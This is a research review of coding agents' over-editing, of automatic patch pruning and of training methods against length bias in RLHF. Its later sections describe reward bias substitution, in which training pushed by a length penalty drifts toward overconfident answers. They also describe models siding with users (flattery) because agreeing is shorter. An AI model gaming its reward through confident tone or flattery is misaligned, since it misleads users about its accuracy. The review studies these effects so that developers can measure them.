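
Mathai and colleagues attribute unnecessary code to the agent's search for a solution. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* disputes this, based on 6,728 successful SWE-bench Verified patches from 18 newer models. It traced every block of changed code to the step in which the agent wrote it. Of the 3,987 blocks that the tests didn't require, agents wrote 83% in steps meant to fix the problem and only about 4% (154 blocks) in debugging steps.

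Those labels don't rule out failed attempts, because an abandoned fix would also count as a fixing step. But agents rarely revised their fixes, and the code they wrote while revising was unneeded only slightly more often than code from the first fix (29% against 25%). Most of the unneeded code was already there when the agent's own tests first passed. So current models seem to write most of it in their first solution, at least for the mostly small Python bugs in this benchmark. Failed attempts may matter more for bugs that take many rounds. Undoing unneeded code and re-running the tests works whether the code came from a failed attempt or the first solution, but grouping edits by test run helps less if the agent wrote everything in one round.

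### Asking the agent to shorten its own patch

Having an agent do the pruning would be simpler. Mathai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Flash, giving it the tests and up to six hours per patch. A result failed if, for example, the bug came back or the patch grew longer.

| What the agent saw | Reduction in patch length | Failed results |
|---|---|---|
| The final patch | 2.1–5.5% | 3.8–6.8% |
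| The record of edits and tests | 10.5–13.4% | 25.5–44.9% |
| Both | 2.4–6.4% | 11.6–17.5% |

The ranges cover patches from the four original agents. Failures were most common when the agent saw the record but not the final patch. When it saw only the final patch, it failed much less often but removed very little. For every agent, TRIM removed at least 1.6 times as much as the best of these settings.

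Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, had a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they asked it to shorten the patches of four repair systems, each system solved 29–44 fewer tasks. A smaller model that they trained for the job cut the average patch from 242% longer than the developer's to 4% longer, and almost always preserved or raised the number of solved tasks. In a more cautious mode, their system keeps the original patch if the shorter one fails the tests. They used the benchmark's own tests for this check, so a team with weaker tests would have less protection.

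Asking models only to delete code may be safer than letting them rewrite it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* showed models their finished patches and asked them to justify every block and drop those they couldn't. This broke only 1.8% of the patches. About two thirds of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but the models found only about a third of all the unneeded blocks. The failure rate might be lower than in the other two experiments because the models were newer or because they could only drop blocks, not rewrite them.

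### Removals that the tests wrongly allow

Tests catch a harmful removal only if they cover the behavior that the removed code provided. Suppose an agent adds a voucher feature to an online shop, including a check for malformed voucher numbers. If no test enters a malformed number, a pruning program will delete the check because the tests still pass without it, and the error will first appear when a customer enters a malformed number.

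Developers' code has the same weakness. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests still passed without 33% of the code blocks in the maintainers' patches. When the researchers also compared how the program behaved with and without each block, they classed only 3% as unneeded.

They then pruned agents' patches using the agents' own tests and the projects' existing ones. This removed 67% of the unneeded blocks of code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed. After pruning, 89.1% of the 2,495 patches still passed the benchmark's hidden tests. That rate makes pruning look safer than it was, because 1,468 of the patches had only one block, which the program never removed. About a quarter of the other 1,027 failed.

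TRIM broke only 3 of 330 patches on the same benchmark. It relied on the tests the agent had run throughout the repair and could undo only whole edits, which may have made it less likely to break a patch. However, nobody has compared the two programs on the same patches.

An agent's tests may not check its fix. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow code, found that the tests that came with merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code in 17 of 28 cases. A pruning program that relied on such tests could remove the fix itself. Before pruning, the team should confirm that at least one test fails on the unfixed code.

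Pruning can also restore code that the agent was right to delete. TRIM counts deleted lines as part of the patch, so undoing a deletion makes the patch shorter. In the delivery example from the previous section, the agent deletes `weight_based_cost()`, which nothing calls any more. The ordinary tests pass with or without the function, so the program puts it back. To prevent this, a team can let the program undo only added code, or include a test that checks that the function is gone.

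New tests also need protection, because deleting one usually leaves the others passing. TRIM removed 18.6% of the changed lines in test files on SWE-bench Verified.

The safest automatic option so far is to remove a block only if the tests pass without it and the model can't justify it. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, 98.3% of patches still worked after this check, but the check found only 27% of the unneeded blocks.

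### What reviewers reject and delete

A maintainer may reject a patch that passes the tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (patches submitted for review), 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

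They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR, which evaluates AI models, therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that passed: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Poor quality includes both verbose code and violations of a project's style, and METR doesn't count them separately, so the study doesn't show how many patches were rejected for bloat. METR had also removed stray debugging files before the review, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

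Public pull requests seldom show whether they were rejected for their size. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from people, and found no stated reason in 67.9% of them. Reviewers called eight of the agents' pull requests too large and none of the people's. This difference could be chance, because at the agents' rate we would expect fewer than two such cases among the 109 human pull requests.

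Many agent pull requests are rejected for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) found that 35.7% of 353 rejected agent pull requests had clear technical failures, such as failing tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as inactivity or duplicate work, and the rest had no visible reason. A team's rejection rate would therefore mostly reflect factors other than bloat.

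#### Which functions reviewers delete

*What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12,343 functions that agents had added in pull requests that were later merged. Only 2.6% of the functions were deleted before the merge. Three quarters of the pull requests were never revised, and in the rest, 9.9% of the added functions were deleted.

The other functions may still have been unnecessary. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reviewers can miss duplicated code in particular. The study used a model to score how closely each new function resembled existing functions in purpose, even if the wording differed. In crewAI, an open-source project, the highest score in each pull request averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Yet across a larger set of Python projects, reviewers' comments were more neutral or positive on agents' pull requests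 than on human ones. The similarity scores come from a single project and don't prove duplication.

Watanabe and colleagues also tried to predict which functions reviewers would delete. Their program used 23 features, such as the length of a function and the number of words in its name. Deleted functions tended to be longer and to have longer names. The program flagged 82.5% of the functions that reviewers deleted, but only about one in twenty of the functions it flagged was deleted. The program is too inaccurate to remove code automatically, but it could help a reviewer decide what to read first.

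GPT-4o, which is much older than today's models, found only 2.6% of the deleted functions. In one case, it predicted that a function would survive because the code was readable and followed good practice, but a reviewer had deleted it. Tidy code can still be unnecessary, and a model given only one function can't determine whether the project needs it.

### A merge procedure

The procedure below combines these findings. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

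| Step | What the team does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Check the tests | Confirm that a new test fails on the old code. If the task requires a removal, add a test that the old code is gone. | Tested in part: removal tests exposed kept code in a third of passing patches, on tasks chosen for their deletions |
| Size alert | Count added and deleted lines outside tests, and list new files. Ask for an explanation above a set limit. | Practice |
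| Automatic pruning | Undo added code piece by piece, leave tests alone, and re-run all the tests each time. | Tested on benchmarks, with a real risk of removing needed code |
| Search for unused and duplicated code | Run a tool that finds unused code, then search for existing functions that do the same job as new ones. | Practice, though Huang and colleagues measured the problem |
| Question new abstractions | Ask what each new class, helper, cache or setting is for. | Practice |

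The size alert should lead reviewers to question a change, not reject it automatically. Google's guideline of about 100 lines is a reasonable starting limit, but a large deletion may be what the task needs. In *Merged, Not Measured*, smaller fixes that removed code were accepted more often than large added mechanisms, although the study doesn't show that size was the reason. Size is also a poor guide to what to cut. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the size of a block was no better than chance at predicting whether it lay outside the functions the developer had changed. Undoing the block and re-running the tests predicted this better.

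The team can estimate in advance how long pruning will take. A patch with three groups of edits, two files and eight single edits needs at most 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 test runs in one pass, or about an hour with a five-minute test suite. On CrashFixer's kernel repairs, a single pass gave the same result as repeated passes in 96.4% of cases. The program can remove a block automatically if the model also fails to justify it, and mark the other candidates for the reviewer.

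The search for duplicates has to go beyond matching text because, as Huang and colleagues point out, ordinary tools miss functions that do the same job with different code. An agent with access to the whole repository can look for these, but a person should compare the functions' behavior before merging them. When Doernenburg's agent rewrote URL-building code instead of calling the existing functions, its copies often lacked an option that the tests needed.

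For each new abstraction, the reviewer can ask the agent what in the task would fail without it. Doernenburg's agent once proposed a cache and couldn't explain why, which was a good reason to leave it out. A fluent answer is weaker evidence for keeping the code, because models asked to justify their code kept about two thirds of the unneeded blocks. If the agent identifies a specific failure, the reviewer can remove the abstraction and check whether that failure occurs. If it identifies only a possible future need, the reviewer can leave the abstraction out under the YAGNI principle ("you aren't gonna need it").

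## Training models for brevity and deletion

Prompts and reviews deal with excess one request or patch at a time. Developers can instead try to train the model not to produce it, by changing the training examples, the reward model or the objective (the formula that training maximizes). All three methods have shortened answers in experiments, but few studies have checked whether the answers stayed as good in other ways.

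### Changing the training data

The simplest change is to balance the preference data so that long and short answers win equally often. On Stack, the dataset from technical forums, Singhal and colleagues found that balancing made answers both shorter and better liked than before RLHF. On WebGPT, balancing shortened answers too much. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers averaged 198 tokens before RLHF, 261 after ordinary RLHF, and 125 after RLHF on balanced data. GPT-4o preferred the answers from balanced data in 25% of comparisons and those from ordinary RLHF in 45%.

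Balancing ignores what the answers say. If the longer answers in the data often won because they contained more, balancing discards some of the evidence that content matters. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead build new pairs that separate content from length:

1. They find a pair in which a reward model prefers a long answer, A, to a shorter one, B.
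2. GPT-4o mini rewrites A at B's length while keeping its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B to the rewritten A, the original preference probably came from length. They add this pair to the training data, with B as the better answer.
3. GPT-4o mini also writes a worse version of A at its original length, for example by removing details. They add this pair too, with A as the better answer.

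The researchers rewrote each answer several times and counted a pair as biased if more than half of the comparisons reversed. Of nearly 50,000 pairs, all chosen because the longer answer had won, 47% counted as biased.

After training with the new reward model, a small language model wrote answers 45% shorter than those from ordinary RLHF. Its win rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. If the judge favored long answers, that bias would have lowered the win rate of the shorter ones, which makes the gain more credible.

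The reward model itself picked the better answer on the benchmark RewardBench only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance. On pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer, it agreed with them 49.3% of the time, up from 24.9%. So the new data removed a strong preference for length without teaching the model much about quality, which makes the higher win rate hard to explain. The labels in step 2 also come from a reward model's choices rather than people's, which is a weakness.

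Developers can also train a model on concise examples. For *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, DatologyAI used data it had curated to train small models to answer questions about images. The largest averaged about 30 tokens per response, while the similarly sized Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 69.1% and 70.4%. DatologyAI's model was also 14.2 points more accurate than one trained on the uncurated data, but curation changed the quality of the examples as well as their length, so that gain can't be attributed to brevity. After a statistical adjustment for length, DatologyAI's models were 4–7 points less accurate than the wordier Qwen models.

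### Changing the reward model

A developer can remove length from the reward model's score without changing the training data. In ODIN, a method from 2024, the reward model has two outputs. The developer trains one to track length and the other to be unrelated to it, then uses only the second to train the language model.

This also discards length where it matters. Bu and colleagues contrast a request to "Explain to me like I'm five", where people tend to prefer longer answers, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, where they want the fact. Their adaptive method adds a third output, which reads the question and sets a weight, w, for length:

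```
reward = quality score + w(question) × length score
```

Suppose a short answer scores 2.0 for quality and 0.5 for length, and a long answer scores 1.8 for quality and 1.5 for length. The short answer has the higher total when w is 0.1 (2.05 to 1.95), but the long one does when w is 0.5 (2.55 to 2.25).

Bu and colleagues compared the methods on WebGPT, using a 7-billion-parameter model that is now old:

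| Reward model | Accuracy | Average answer after RLHF | Wins and losses against ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 261 tokens | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 125 tokens | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 tokens | 28% and 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 228 tokens | 37% and 28% |

The adaptive method was the only one that won more comparisons than it lost. It also shortened answers the least, with answers 13% shorter than those from ordinary RLHF and still longer than those from before RLHF. The one-point gain in accuracy is too small to mean much.

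Two other methods refine the separation of length from quality. Many corrections for length bias assume that reward rises linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead train a small extra model to learn the actual relationship and correct for it. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* treats length as a requirement that a user may state, separate from preferences about meaning, so its training is also meant to help models follow length instructions.

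These corrections are useful only if the reward model favors length. Bu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that not every combination of model and data produced this bias. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested even favored concise math solutions. A developer who corrects such a model for a bias toward length could end up with answers that are too short.

### Changing the objective

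SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, is an early example of changing the training objective. It scores an answer by the average log probability of its tokens, whereas DPO adds up how much each token's log probability has changed since training began. If every token has a log probability of −1, a 100-token answer and a 300-token answer both average −1, although their sums are −100 and −300. Averaging stops the number of tokens from affecting the score directly. It doesn't correct the preference data, so if raters mostly chose longer answers, the model can still learn to write long answers.

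#### A length penalty

A length penalty subtracts an amount from the reward for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, used this version:

```
new reward = reward − λ × tokens / 100
```

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at 4, a 200-token answer that scores 10 ends up with 10 − 8 = 2. A 150-token answer that scores 9 ends up with 9 − 6 = 3, so training favors the shorter answer.

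Subtracting a length penalty from the reward can favor a brief answer even when it is useless. GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question, can make this worse. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, of 100 and 300 tokens, and both get a reward of 0. A small penalty of 0.001 per token changes the rewards to −0.1 and −0.3. Their mean is −0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.1, so the short wrong answer gets an advantage of +1. Each correct answer got the same advantage in the earlier GRPO example, where half the answers were right.

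Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tried subtracting length penalties of several strengths from the reward. In every case the model quickly wrote shorter answers and its task reward fell.

#### Rescaling the reward within a group

Li and colleagues propose multiplying instead. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), shrinks each reward according to how long the answer is compared with the others in its group:

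```
new reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)
```

With the same two lengths, 100 and 300 tokens (an average of 200), and α set to 0.33, the short answer's reward is multiplied by 1 / (1 + 0.33 × 0.5), or 0.86, and the long answer's by 0.67. If both rewards are 0, they stay at 0, so the short answer has no advantage. If the long answer's reward is 0.8, it falls to 0.54, and the short answer needs a reward of at least 0.63 before the adjustment to beat it.

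The protection is complete only when the rewards are zero. If both answers earn a mediocre 0.5, the rescaled rewards are 0.43 and 0.33, and dividing by the standard deviation again gives the short one an advantage of +1. A small α does most to keep length from dominating. Li and colleagues choose the largest α at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost never gets a negative advantage.

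The chat runs used an α of only 0.00133. At that setting, the 300-token answer beats the 100-token one if its reward is about 0.001 higher, so length is almost a tiebreaker. It would matter most late in training, once most answers score about equally well, which would explain why answers in these runs first grew and then shrank.

The results for two Qwen3 models are the best reported in this section. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval both use an LLM judge, and the AlpacaEval score is the length-controlled win rate.

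| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Average tokens | AlpacaEval score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

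Training with ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. GR3 kept them at 1,178 while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. The Arena-Hard score isn't corrected for length, so a judge biased toward long answers would have favored ordinary GRPO. GR3's lead on AlpacaEval is less certain, because Hu and colleagues found that that benchmark's length correction can inflate the scores of concise answers.

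In these chat runs, GR3 kept the model from becoming wordier but did not reduce the wordiness it already had. A developer whose model is too wordy before training would need another method as well. GR3 did shorten output on math and programming tasks. On one programming benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 4,121 tokens to 2,127 and scored slightly higher. But those counts include the model's reasoning, so they don't show that its programs became shorter.

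### How a length penalty can move the problem elsewhere

A reward model usually has several biases. If training can no longer raise the score through length, it may do so through another feature, such as a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

The demonstration used Llama 3.2 3B, trained with GRPO and the penalty described above. It included four runs each with λ set to 0 (no penalty), 4 and 8.

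| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer comes with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that the stated confidence is useless. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the experiment detected no change in the model's tendency to give in to a user. In the runs without a penalty, accuracy on the open questions and both confidence measures stayed the same as before training, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

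Expressions of doubt add words, so a length penalty discourages them. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also discouraged them. Training a model with both a length penalty and one of these reward models would therefore favor answers that sound certain.

The rise in confidence is small, though, and the fall in accuracy may have a simpler cause. A model that writes less may do less reasoning before it answers, and multiple-choice questions may need less reasoning because the options are already listed. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from substitution. It also tested only one small model, and a model that reasons before replying might lose less accuracy. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

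#### Why the usual tests miss it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still picks the better answer in each pair. Training then produces new answers, which may differ from the test answers in the features that the reward model still favors.

Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction, which subtracts the trend between length and reward, to five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval answers together, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But GRPO compares answers to the same question, and in those comparisons the four newest models favored shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their original length preference in either direction. On grade-school math, the same four favored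 longer answers more than they had before the correction.

They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can settle the matter, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. The proof uses an artificial case in which the reward is the sum of an answer's length, another surface feature and its quality, all measured on the same scale. Call the other feature confidence. If the developer removes length from the sum and training works perfectly, the average of each remaining feature changes by

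```
change = − (correlation with length in the starting model's answers) / β
```

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β at 1, a version of their example gives four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
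| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident ones |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows differ only in the starting model. They use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so their test scores are the same. The proof shows that bad outcomes can occur despite good test scores, but not how often they do.

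Ranking tests also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction doubles every score, the reward model still ranks all answers in the same order. But doubling the scores has the same effect on training as halving β, so the language model drifts further from where it started.

#### How the published methods measure up

By this standard, a study can rule out substitution only if it examines answers from the newly trained model and reports both their quality and the features that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues checked 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training, and none reported enough to rule it out.

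- Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues tested the methods again. The paper by Bu and colleagues is among the five, apparently because of the balanced data it used for comparison and not because of its adaptive method.
- Twelve found that the newly trained model's answers had improved, but did not report the other features needed.
- The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of such answers at all.

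None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained model's answers, so nobody can tell whether the methods failed. The standard is also strict, because if quality doesn't improve, it counts any change in another surface feature as substitution, even a welcome one such as less flattery.

GR3 meets half of the standard. Li and colleagues tested the trained models' answers and found them better, but for chat they report only benchmark scores and lengths, not whether the answers still express doubt. This matters because they used the same reward model as Lamparth and colleagues. GR3 removes the incentive to give short, useless answers, but if the reward model scores a confident tone too highly, the trained model will learn that preference. GR3's mild penalty may put less pressure on models to drop expressions of doubt, though no one has measured this.

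Kim et al. and Bu et al. report lengths and win rates for newly trained models, but a win rate can rise while answers become overconfident, especially if the judge scores confident answers higher. DatologyAI's accuracy figures are harder to inflate with a confident tone, but they don't show whether a model is less confident when it is wrong.

### Training a model to delete

Making a coding agent's answers shorter doesn't make it more likely to remove code. In a small pilot, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether training on more examples of deletion would. They added 12,821 such examples to the code data used to train a 7-billion-parameter model after pretraining. The examples comprised 10,000 edits to single files and 2,821 repairs to whole repositories, and made up about 0.7% of the training tokens. A second copy of the model had the same training without them.

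The table gives the results on CanItDelete, where the whole task is to remove code, and on three benchmarks of general code editing.

| Result | Without deletion examples | With deletion examples | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CanItDelete: correct | 6.5% | 13.7% | +7.2 |
| CanItDelete: some target code left | 80.4% | 66.5% | −13.9 |
| CanItDelete: target gone, but the edit was invalid | 13.1% | 19.8% | +6.7 |
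| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 30.7% | +5.3 |
| CanItEdit | 44.3% | 45.7% | +1.4 |
| EditBench | 39.3% | 39.1% | −0.2 |

The model left target code behind less often, but only about half of that improvement became correct edits. In the rest, it removed the target but spoiled the edit in another way, mostly by also deleting code it should have kept. This over-deletion rose from 10.6% to 16.8%. As with the length penalty, training against one fault made another more common. Here the increase was visible because the benchmark counts the two faults separately.

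The gain on SWE-bench Verified, about 27 more solved issues out of 500, is the most surprising result because the deletion examples didn't target that benchmark. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that 377 of its tasks involve deleting code, while the other two benchmarks focus less on deletion and their scores barely changed. But 2,821 of the added examples were repository repairs, which SWE-bench also tests, so the extra practice might have helped even without any deletion. Training a third copy of the model on the same number of ordinary repairs would have shown which explanation is right.

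The pilot also compares only one trained model of each kind, so repeating the training could give a different gap. The researchers ran each benchmark three times and reported the average without the variation between runs. Even after the extra training, the model failed 86% of the deletion tasks, while the best model in the main study failed 21%. The pilot makes lack of practice a plausible cause of deletion avoidance, but it doesn't show that more examples would help a leading model.

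### What to measure before accepting the change

A developer should compare the newly trained model with one that had the same training without the change for brevity. Comparing it only with the starting model would mix the effects of the change with those of the rest of the training. Both models then answer the same new questions, and the developer measures at least four things:

| Measure | A practical test |
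|---|---|
| Length | Excess over the shortest sufficient answer, for each type of request |
| Accuracy | Open factual questions, as well as multiple choice |
| Confidence | Ask for a confidence level with each answer, and compare the levels for right and wrong answers |
| Flattery | Dispute the model's correct answers, and count how often it gives in |

Training for brevity could also encourage flattery, because agreeing takes fewer words. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people who had described a conflict in which other readers thought them at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. Their length penalty didn't make the small Llama model detectably more compliant, but the result might differ with another model or reward.

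About 200 open questions are enough to detect a loss as large as the 15 points on TriviaQA, but detecting a three-point loss takes about 2,000. An LLM judge that rates the answers shouldn't be the reward model used in training or follow the same scoring instructions, because it could then share the reward model's biases. For a coding model, the developer should also count incomplete deletions and over-deletions separately.

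Developers can run a check that takes less compute before any training. The starting model generates several answers to each question, and the old and corrected reward models each score them. If the corrected model's top-scoring answers are shorter than the old model's but also more confident or less accurate, training will probably exaggerate the difference. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the check with a starting model from another family, since the same correction can help one model and harm another.

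If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the extra length probably contained something the answers needed.
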